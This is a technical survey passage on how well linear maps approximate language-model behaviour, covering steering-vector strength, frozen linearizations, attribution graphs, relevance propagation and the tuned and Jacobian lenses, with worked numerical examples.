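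log Σ_v p_v exp(a δ_v) - a Σ_v p_v δ_v

For small a, the KL divergence is a²/2 times the variance of δ_v, so it starts out flat. For large a, it grows in proportion to a. If two tokens are equally likely and their logit difference changes by 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8, the divergence is 0.03, 0.12, 0.43, 1.33 or 3.31, respectively. A flat start in the KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of nonlinearity. The distances that Janiak and colleagues measured don't have this problem, because a linear response would make them grow in proportion to a from the start.

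Some sparse autoencoders are trained partly to preserve the model's output, so their reconstruction errors tend to lie in directions that have little effect on that output. When *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* extended these errors beyond their original length, the output's divergence from the original stayed low until a length of around 50, then rose sharply. A direction that is harmless at one length can therefore evidently be very harmful at another. For autoencoders trained only to reproduce the residual stream, the divergence curves stayed close to those for a random baseline.

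### From weak to strong perturbations

Luick shrank one token's first residual stream vector and found that the response in Gemma-2-2B was proportional to the perturbation up to about 10%. The relative sizes of the effects at later positions stayed the same up to about 30%, even after their overall size stopped being proportional. In GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B, Luick found that the response was also proportional between 0.05% and 5%.

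In Gemma, the proportional growth held at every depth, and the response was nearly perpendicular to the unperturbed stream after the first layer. Luick found that one minus the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed streams grew with the square of the perturbation's strength. This is consistent with a linear response, because when a vector moves a small distance perpendicular to its original direction, the angle grows in proportion to the distance, and one minus the cosine grows with the square of the angle.

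The 10% limit probably doesn't apply to perturbations in other directions. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, and the first attention layer normalizes its input, so the normalized vector at this position stays the same. The perturbation has an effect only because the layer then adds its output to a shorter vector. A perturbation that changes the vector's direction affects the first layer immediately.

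#### A test with perturbed weights

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* gives unusually clear figures for how a linear approximation of the logits gets worse with scale, although it perturbs the model's weights and not its residual stream. The experiment added random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and tested it on Countdown, a number puzzle. It counted the cases in which the noise changed the most likely token, and checked how often the linearized logits reproduced the change:

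| Standard deviation of the noise | Changes reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The paper's other experiments use a noise scale of 0.001. Between 0.00025 and 0.004, the share of changes that the approximation misses roughly doubles each time the noise doubles: 2.5%, 5.3%, 10.3%, 24.1% and 52.8%. It would explain this pattern if the error grew with the square of the noise scale while the effect grew in proportion to the scale.

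The percentages don't carry over to perturbations of the residual stream, because those perturbations don't change the weights, so there are no weight changes to multiply each other. The test also counts only tokens that did change, so it ignores cases where the approximation predicted a change that didn't happen, and it doesn't measure errors in the size of the logits. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026), which is about the size of training steps, argues that skip connections keep the logits' response to weight changes closer to linear, and that very deep networks without them can have much larger curvature.

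### Steering: a straight line in logits, a curve in probability

The most common large perturbations are steering vectors. Researchers usually compute one by averaging the stream over texts that show some behaviour, such as cheerfulness, and subtracting the average over texts that don't. They multiply the result by a strength a and add it to the stream during generation.

How the effect depends on a is easy to misread, because softmax bends the curve even if everything before it is linear. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the logit difference starts at -4, and each unit of strength raises it by 1:

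| Strength | Logit difference | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -4 | 2% |
| 2 | -2 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 98% |

As steering strength increases, the logit difference rises steadily, while the probability changes little at first, rises sharply around a threshold, and then levels off. Judged by probability alone, steering therefore seems to stop working.

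If the logit difference is b + k a, the threshold is at a = -b/k. The threshold depends on the prompt, through b, as well as on the vector. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) fits such curves to a model's preference for long time horizons. In one condition, Gemma2-2B already assigned the long horizon a probability of 0.93 before any steering, so its curve had no threshold to measure.

With more than two tokens, a token's probability can rise and then fall even when all the logits change linearly. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and each unit of perturbation strength raises their logits by 0, 1 and 2. The middle token reaches 32% at a strength of 2.25, then falls to 14% at a strength of 4, when the third token has 84%. A token's probability rises only while its logit grows faster than the average growth rate of all the logits, weighted by their tokens' current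 probabilities. That average increases as the token with the fastest-growing logit gains probability.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this happens to most tokens in a simplified model whose logits are a fixed matrix times a vector, with no layers in between. They also show that the probability of the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve. The model's average loss grows with a², at a rate given by the variance of the tokens' logit changes. The loss has no term proportional to a because the model is perfectly trained, so its loss starts at a minimum.

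They then tested eleven real language models with 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For each concept, they computed the vector from 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it. Most tokens that were likely at high strength showed the predicted rise and fall. To measure the concept itself, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another language model judge them. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, had the predicted U shape near zero but levelled off at high strength.

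A linear effect on the logits can still make a token's probability show a threshold, follow an S-shaped curve, or rise and then fall. To test for linearity, we therefore have to measure the logits or the log-odds, log(p/(1 - p)), where p is that probability.

A good straight-line fit to some other score does not establish that the response is linear. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards five moral values, such as care and fairness, and fitted a straight line to the response for each, with an R² of at least 0.90. But a straight line fitted to the two-answer curve above, extended to nine evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 8, would have an R² of about 0.96, even though the curve is clearly S-shaped. Such a line can still summarize the strength of an effect.

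### Steering combined with examples in the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did fit log-odds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted a particular persona, such as a narcissistic one. They placed up to 128 examples of the persona's answers before the question and steered with a difference-of-means vector at various strengths. Their formula for the log-odds is

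b + k a + γ N^(1-β)

where a is the strength, N is the number of examples, and b, k, γ and β are fitted constants.

This is a kind of additivity test, because the formula requires a unit of steering to have the same effect regardless of the number of examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones across five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona's answer to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Near that point, a slightly stronger vector or a few more examples can change the model's usual answer. No new mechanism is needed to explain why the change looks sudden.

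Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, so their results don't show that steering has the same effect on each question. They also included only strengths at which the behaviour keeps changing in the same direction, from -3 to 3 for three personas and from -1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. The effect broke down at larger strengths. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. Within those limits, their results are the best evidence here that a large perturbation can have a nearly linear effect.

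### Reversed effects

Results are less regular for single prompts. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 sets of questions, each about a different behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. Braun computed each steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, measuring the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't.

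On some questions, steering towards a behaviour lowered this difference. Softmax can't be the cause, because the difference is measured in logits. Too little data is also unlikely to be the cause, because about 150 questions were enough to give a stable vector for most sets.

Braun instead found two properties of the training data that predict how well steering works. The steering vector is the average of one difference vector per question, the stream with the matching answer minus the stream with the other answer. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals where these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the streams for the two answers were clearly separated along the steering vector. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, which produced vectors with different directions but similar overall success.

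Braun concludes that these behaviours often have nonlinear representations, which a single direction can't capture. That may be right, but steering can have reversed effects without nonlinear representations. To first order, steering changes the logit difference by a (g_l · d), and the gradient g_l is different for every prompt. Where g_l · d is negative, even a tiny amount of steering moves the logit difference the wrong way, as that prompt's Jacobian correctly predicts.

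Reversals therefore rule out a linear map that gives one vector the same effect on all prompts, but the effect on each prompt could still be linear in a. Computing the gradient on the reversed prompts would settle this, but the thesis doesn't do this. Its overall score for each behaviour is the slope of a line fitted to the average logit differences at seven strengths from -1.5 to 1.5, which assumes a roughly linear response.

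### Predicting where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, makes a stronger claim about linearity. With C for the final normalization followed by the unembedding, Billa argues that

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so we can predict the effect of a steering vector d by putting d itself through the logit lens.

Taken literally, this isn't a good approximation, because it ignores how d changes the normalization's divisor. For RMSNorm without a bias, the exact relation is

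C(h + d) = [r(h) C(h) + r(d) C(d)] / r(h + d)

where r is the root mean square that the normalization divides by. The vector's own logits do count, but with a weight that depends on its length. The formula also leaves out every later block, so at best it describes the direct path.

Billa's measurements are more useful than the formula. The main measure is the share of prompts on which the logit lens at a given layer ranks the right next word first. Across 24 simple concepts, a concept's highest share at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the target word's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is trivial, because many concepts score close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with a share above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B.

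The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to replace London with Paris worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13. Steering at early layers did nothing, even though a trained classifier could identify the concepts from the residual stream with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. Steering refusal, however, worked at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For a behaviour like refusal, later layers may do more than pass on a word.

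Some concepts failed despite a fairly high score. For odd and even numbers, the vector's own logits ranked the word "odd" only 13,440th. For gender, they correctly favoured "she", but its probability rose by only 0.012. Billa attributes this small rise to the word's starting probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But softmax responds most strongly near a probability of 0.5, and a logit increase of 1 would raise 0.4 to 0.64. If 0.4 is typical of the individual prompts, the observed rise corresponds to a logit change of only about 0.05, so this vector barely affected the logits.

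*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests linearity across directions. It assumes that the behaviour responds only to a perturbation's component along the difference-of-means vector, so the effect is proportional to the perturbation's strength times the cosine between its direction and that vector. It compares 14 directions in each of six cases, with strengths set so that all have the same side effects. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted sizes were right for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, but too small in two places where the results were unstable.

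This also helps explain why a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be bad for steering. The directions best for detection had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference-of-means vector, and they could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the limit on side effects.

### What happens at high strength

Normalization limits the size of the logits, so a linear prediction, which grows in proportion to the perturbation, eventually overshoots. In the two-coordinate stream (3, 4), dividing by the length gives a logit difference (first coordinate minus second) of -0.2. Adding (a, 0) before normalizing initially raises this difference by 0.224 per unit of a. At a = 1, the true rise is 0.20, close to the predicted 0.224. At a = 5, the true rise is 0.65, but the prediction is 1.12. At a = 50, the stream points almost entirely along the perturbation, and the true rise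 is 1.12, a tenth of the predicted 11.2.

The same thing happens in a full transformer. As the steering strength a grows, the normalized input to every later layer approaches the normalized steering vector, so the layers' outputs stay bounded while a d keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach W_U norm(d), whatever the prompt. In their experiments at a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for the concept of joy included "happiness" and "laughter". At this extreme, the logit lens applied to d predicts the logits correctly and the Jacobian is useless, while the reverse is true at very low strength. Most practical steering uses strengths in between, where neither method is guaranteed to be accurate.

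Text usually becomes incoherent well before this limit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 and scored the output with automated evaluators. Expression of the intended trait peaked at a low to moderate strength and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. The trait probably weakens because incoherent text can't express it. Errors can also build up during generation, because the model continues from text it has already generated under steering.

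In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 models began producing Chinese words for the target emotion at a strength of 0.03, six times the suggested starting value. A linear effect could also explain this, if the vector raises the logits of the emotion's words in both languages.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a less regular response to steering a model's eagerness to use tools. Intermediate steering strengths made performance worse, while high strengths led to a new, stable kind of behaviour. The model's router could have caused abrupt changes, but we can't tell from the response alone whether it did.

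The paper also argues that the text's coherence depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its size, because at a multiplier of 3 one vector worked and another caused a collapse. But the vectors had lengths of 10.58 and 28.54, so the perturbations were about 32 and 86 units long. This difference in length could explain the different results, though direction may well matter.

### Choosing a strength

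Results that support linearity and results that contradict it mostly come from different measurements. Linear fits are close for the log-odds of two fixed answers, averaged over many questions, when steering is applied at a layer where it works and within a limited range of strengths. Failures appear on single prompts, in generated text, at unsuitable layers, or at strengths where the perturbation dominates the residual stream. Averaging can also hide nonlinearity, because if thresholds vary widely across prompts, the average may look smooth even though each prompt's response is abrupt.

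Differences in threshold also make it hard to choose one steering strength for all prompts. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), which steers diffusion language models, proves that no constant strength works for every example if the most resistant one needs a strength that makes the model's text incoherent. The argument doesn't depend on the type of model. Even when every prompt responds linearly, the threshold -b/k differs between prompts because b and k do, and a strength that suits a resistant prompt is too high for one already leaning towards the target.

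*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) sets each model's dose to the highest steering strength that passes two checks in the positive and negative directions separately. First, at least 75% of the generated turns must be coherent, which rules out very short or repetitive texts. Second, when the model processes the generated text again without the steering vector, its residual stream must show a statistically significant shift in the intended direction.

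These checks find a strength that works, but that strength may be far outside the linear range. Anyone who wants to predict the effect from a gradient also needs to compare the predicted and true logit differences at that strength, separately for each prompt.

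## Exact linear maps for one input, made by freezing the nonlinear parts

A frozen linearization is a matrix that gives the network's output when multiplied by the input it was built from. To build it, we run the model on a prompt, record the quantities that make its layers nonlinear, and treat them as constants. Only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices remain, so everything from a chosen layer to the logits becomes a single linear map. The Jacobian is the best linear map for small changes around that input, but multiplying it by the input does not give the network's output.

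### What we hold fixed

| Part | Full computation | Held fixed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | γ ⊙ x / r | the scale r | division by a constant |
| Attention head | Σ_j p_ij W_O W_V x_j | the weights p_ij | a fixed weighted sum |
| Swish | z · sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(z) | z times a constant |
| SwiGLU neuron | Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out | the Swish factor | w_in · x times a constant |

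GELU can be frozen in the same way as Swish, since it also multiplies z by a factor that depends on z. ReLU needs no freezing, because its output is already its slope times its input. In a mixture-of-experts model, we would also freeze the router's choice of experts and the weights it gives them. Any bias vectors add a constant to the result.

Deep learning software can treat a number as a constant when it calculates gradients, without changing the forward pass. Treating the quantities in the third column this way makes an ordinary Jacobian calculation return the frozen map.

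### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this to whole models, from the token embeddings to the final vector that the unembedding turns into logits. The result, the "detached Jacobian", has one matrix J⁺_i for each input token:

y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

Here x_i is the embedding of token i and y is the final vector. Each matrix depends on the entire prompt but multiplies only its own token's embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072.

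The relative error of the reconstruction was about 10^-3 with 16-bit numbers and 10^-6 with 32-bit numbers. The later workshop version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses double precision and reduces the error to below 10^-13. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it is only rounding error. Multiplying the embeddings by the ordinary Jacobian gives a vector far from the correct one.

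The workshop version covers Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, as well as Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. The largest model in the first version was a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B.

### Reconstructing an output and predicting a response

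Suppose a function of one number has the form f(x) = x · g(x). At a particular x, the frozen slope is g(x), and multiplying it by x gives exactly f(x). But the derivative is

f′(x) = g(x) + x · g′(x)

and this determines the response to a small change. The frozen slope leaves out the second term, so its relative error doesn't go to zero as the change gets smaller. For Swish, where g is the sigmoid:

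| x | Output | Frozen slope | Frozen slope times x | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | -0.238 | 0.119 | -0.238 | -0.091 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 4.967 | 0.993 | 4.967 | 1.027 |

The frozen map reproduces the output exactly in every row. At x = -2, however, its slope has the wrong sign, so it predicts a rise when a small increase in x actually lowers the output.

On a graph of f, the frozen slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to (x, f(x)), and the true slope is the slope of the tangent at that point. The frozen slope therefore gives the exact change in output for one large change in x, setting it to zero. From x = -2, this raises the output by 0.238, while the tangent predicts a fall of 0.18.

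With two factors, we can also choose what to freeze. In the gated neuron, the gate has an input of 5 and the other factor is 2. If we again treat the gate as passing its input on unchanged, the activation is 5 × 2 = 10.

| Linear map | Applied to the input itself | Predicted rise if both factors increase by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen at 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Other factor frozen at 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Half the Jacobian | 10 | 3.5 |
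| Jacobian | 20 | 7 |
| True value | 10 | 8 |

Three maps reproduce the activation exactly but predict different responses to a perturbation. The Jacobian predicts the response best, although its value for the activation is off by a factor of two. Golden's method freezes the gate.

Exact reconstruction is easy to achieve. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix y xᵀ / |x|² maps x to y, and we can compute it from x and y alone. A frozen linearization is much more informative because it consists of the model's own weights and attention patterns, so it shows how each token's contribution reaches the output. But a reconstruction error of 10^-13 only confirms that the linearization was constructed correctly, and is no evidence about how the output changes when the input is perturbed.

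Both versions of the paper state that the map is valid only at the input where it was computed. The first calls this "locally linear", which is confusing because "local" normally includes a neighbourhood of the point. The second says "pointwise" instead. *Equivalent Linear Mappings* also argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens, never points in between. But the neighbourhood does matter when someone adds a vector to the residual stream, because this can produce points in between.

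The frozen map is exact for any perturbation, however large, that leaves all the frozen quantities unchanged. For example, if only the second factor of the gated neuron rises, from 2 to 6, the activation rises by 20, as the map with the frozen gate predicts.

### Low rank and steering

Golden mainly uses the matrices to look at their singular vectors. *Equivalent Linear Mappings* measures how concentrated the matrices are with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A stable rank of 1 means that the matrix has only one output direction. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

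Many of the leading directions correspond to recognizable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B matched possible next words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions matched "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only" as the next word, directions clearly matched related words such as "highway" and "exit" by layer 25. Directions from early layers were unintelligible.

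A low stable rank doesn't by itself support the paper's conclusion that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation. A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, but if the input has components 0.05 and 1 along the corresponding singular vectors, the output has components 0.5 and 1, so most of it comes from the direction with the smaller singular value. The singular values describe how the matrix acts on arbitrary vectors, but the frozen map is only guaranteed to reproduce the model's output for one input.

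Golden also used the matrices for steering. The method computes J⁺ at an intermediate layer for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixes the result with the new prompt's own activations:

λ f(x_new) + (1 - λ) J⁺(x_steer) x_new

Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B described a Golden Gate Bridge trail in the Grand Canyon. The paper presents this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content, but the evidence is three examples, which it calls pilot results. If the matrices at that layer are also close to rank 1, they map almost every input to nearly the same direction, and the method would differ little from adding an ordinary steering vector.

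### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze less of the model and replace the rest. Their aim is to trace, for one prompt, the intermediate steps that lead to a particular next token. They worked with an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a substitute for the MLP layers, a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of up to 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. Each feature reads one direction of the stream at one layer, stays at zero below a threshold, and can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one.
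2. On the chosen prompt, they added back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, as a constant at each layer and position.
3. They froze the attention patterns and the divisors of the normalizations.

An ordinary MLP between two features would make the effect of one on the other nonlinear. Here there are no MLPs left in between, and the attention layers only move vectors with fixed weights. The input to feature t, before its threshold, is therefore an exact sum:

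input to t = Σ_s a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of an earlier feature and w_(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through skip connections and frozen heads. Token embeddings and the constants from step 2 contribute similar terms. An attribution graph draws the active features as nodes and the terms of these sums as edges.

On the original prompt, this local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model, again by construction. Without the corrections from step 2 and with attention running normally, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

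Unlike Golden's map, the replacement model can respond nonlinearly, because a perturbation can push features across their thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well its responses match those of the real model. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigns. The rank correlation was 0.72. Both were absolute values, so the test doesn't show whether the graph's signs are correct. Influence through all paths predicted effects on the output better than the direct edges alone.

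A second test perturbed both models at single positions and compared the resulting changes in the stream. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over subsequent layers, so the predicted direction gradually got worse and the predicted size could become completely wrong, especially with larger sets of features. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalization, which no longer counteracts changes that increase the stream's norm.

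These figures overstate the method's accuracy in one respect, because the tests kept the attention patterns frozen in the real model too and so left out any error caused by changes in attention. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that, under these conditions, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph's prediction, so only the indirect effects really test the graph.

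Tests of individual mechanisms mostly succeeded. For "36+59=", reversing the features in Haiku that represent a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the features for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. But setting features to zero often didn't change an output. The experimenters had to set them to negative multiples of their normal values, probably because the graph captures only part of each mechanism.

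### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older family of methods, freezes the same quantities for another purpose, which is to divide a logit among the neurons of each earlier layer. It works backward from the logit one layer at a time, so that the shares in every layer add up to the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the rule for activation functions, which assigns a function's input the same share as its output.

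Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list such rules for each part of a transformer. The rules hold constant the same quantities as Golden's method, except in gated neurons, where they halve the gradient of the product. Applying the simplest LRP rule for linear layers then means multiplying each activation by its gradient. Without biases, the shares add up to the logit for the same reason that Golden's matrices reproduce the output.

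RelP uses this modified gradient in attribution patching. For patches of the residual stream on sentences with swapped names, the correlation with activation patching rose in all eight models tested, including these four:

| Model | True gradient | Modified gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 |

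The largest model had the weakest result. These gains, like the one for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, came from the rules for normalization and activation functions and, in the Qwen2 and Gemma models, from the halved gradient. They are not evidence for freezing attention, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use the listed rule for attention weights in any of these experiments. The gradient therefore still included the pattern term.

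Part of the reason the frozen derivative predicts the effects of patching better than the true derivative may be that patching makes large changes. The frozen slope of an activation function is exact when the input changes all the way to zero, while the tangent is exact only for tiny changes. Replacing an activation with its value from another prompt is often closer to setting it to zero than to changing it slightly.

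You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested frozen attention in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They removed each token of a text separately, measured the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with LRP's relevance scores. The model was BERT, a small encoder from 2018, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On the short texts of the SST dataset, the correlation was 0.52 with attention weights held constant and 0.22 with a rule that also passes relevance back through the softmax. On the longer reviews of IMDB, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the gain from freezing attention came from the middle and later layers.

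They offer two explanations. First, the softmax rule assigns relevance to a head's attention scores even when the head spreads its attention evenly by default. Second, the rule relies on a first-order approximation around the current scores, which can be far off when a token is removed.

You et al. also show that the shares can depend on how a program orders its multiplications. For example, the relevance of each product in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 might be split equally between its two factors. The shares of 2, 3 and 4 are then 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Both sets of shares add up to 24, as they should, but setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by the full 24.

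### What freezing attention gains and loses

The best argument for freezing attention is that it separates what a head moves from why it attends where it does, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021. With the attention pattern fixed, the first question has an exact answer in which the contributions add up. Freezing can also make estimates less noisy, since gradients through many softmaxes and normalizations are often unreliable in large models.

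A graph built with frozen attention doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, which is sometimes what matters. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt in Haiku linked the prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show the role of "Aunt". They also asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", but left out how the model recognized 1945 as correct. They say frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, so Kamath and colleagues later added an analysis of attention scores.

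Predictions about perturbations have the same problem, because a frozen map leaves out both redirected attention and the rescaling by the final normalization.

For any perturbation, we can check how much of the first-order effect freezing leaves out. One forward-mode differentiation pass gives the full Jacobian's prediction, and a second pass with the frozen quantities held constant gives the frozen prediction. The difference is the part of the effect that passes through changes in attention patterns, normalization scales and gates. In the gated neuron above, it is 7 - 5 = 2. If the difference is small, a small perturbation acts mainly through the paths that freezing keeps, but a larger perturbation can still make a saturated attention head switch to a different position.

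## One linear map per layer, averaged over many inputs

A Jacobian or a frozen map is specific to one prompt, so we have to recalculate it for each new one. With a single matrix M_l for each layer, we could calculate W_U M_l d once and use it to predict the effect of the perturbation d on the logits for any prompt, apart from the final normalization. The direct path already provides such a matrix, the identity, but it leaves out the later layers' effects.

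One way to find a better matrix is to fit it to data so that it predicts the model's output from the stream at layer l. Another is to average the Jacobians computed on many prompts. The two methods can give very different matrices.

### A fitted map: the tuned lens

The tuned lens, from the 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, has a matrix A_l and a bias vector b_l for each layer. It computes

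W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

and training adjusts A_l and b_l until the resulting probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. The bias supplies what later layers add on every input, which the logit lens omits.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token probabilities. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it did so better than the logit lens at every depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in the first third of the network, almost all of the improvement came from the bias. The matrix A_l was close to the identity there, and without the bias the two lenses gave nearly the same readout.

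For a perturbation in those early layers, the tuned lens predicts much the same effect as the direct path, because the bias cancels when we compare two runs. The tuned lens is still far better at predicting the next token.

### Averaged slopes for a single relation

Hernandez and colleagues used averaged Jacobians to study how models recall facts, such as the capital of a country. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, restate the method and test it on newer models. Let s be the middle-layer stream at the last token of the subject, for example "France", and let f(s) be the final stream at the position where the model gives its answer. For a few reference subjects s_i, we compute the Jacobian J_i of f at s_i. The approximation for a new subject is then

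f(s) ≈ mean of f(s_i) + β · mean of J_i (s - s_i)

With β = 1, this is the average of the first-order approximations around the reference subjects. The first term doesn't depend on the subject, and at β = 1 it dominates, so the formula gives much the same answer for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues therefore chose a separate β for each relation. Rohweder and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5. Where the best value is above 1, the averaged slopes seem to understate how much the output changes between subjects.

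The approximation works much better for some relations than for others. In OLMo 3 7B, with eight reference subjects, its top token matched the model's for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

To find out what each term contributes, Rohweder and colleagues combined terms from different relations, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The constant term for capitals combined with the slope term for largest cities gave 12 correct capitals, as many as with its own slope term. When they combined the constant term for largest cities with the slope term for capitals, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. The constant terms alone gave no correct answers. The constant term therefore determines whether the formula gives a capital or a largest city, while the slope terms carry information about the country. The slope terms are partly interchangeable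 between the two relations, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one matrix on many kinds of prompt.

They also averaged Jacobians on a neutral prompt, "[name] is known for", and measured how highly the result ranked the model's answer to each specific question. Across 28 relations in OLMo, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the relation-specific maps. In the other six models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in two of them, GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the plain logit lens predicted accuracy better than the averaged Jacobians. Linear maps seem to work best where the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent, as with a country's capital but not, for most people, their father's name.

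### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic extended the average from one relation to text in general. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one matrix per layer:

J_l = mean over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

The mean covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. For each prompt, the calculation goes as follows:

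1. Run the model and store the stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final stream and add up its values at all positions.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the stream at every layer and position.
4. At each layer, average the gradients over positions. This gives one row of the prompt's matrix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other coordinate.

J_l is the average of these matrices over all prompts. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 prompts require about 4 million backward passes, which software can batch. Far fewer prompts may be enough, since in Sonnet 4.5 a lens averaged over only ten prompts did better than the logit and tuned lenses.

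To read a stream vector, the lens replaces all later layers with J_l and then applies the usual last steps:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens. The row of W_U J_l for a token is that token's lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues use these vectors mainly to argue that language models have something like the "global workspace" that one theory of the brain links to conscious access. That claim needs evidence well beyond a good linear approximation.

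For a fixed perturbation d, the mean of J d over many contexts is the mean of J, multiplied by d. So J_l d is the average first-order effect of adding d in the contexts used to build the lens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses the same fact to show that, among small perturbations of equal length, a token's lens vector raises that token's score the most on average, to first order, if we ignore the changing scale of the final normalization.

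#### Sums and averages

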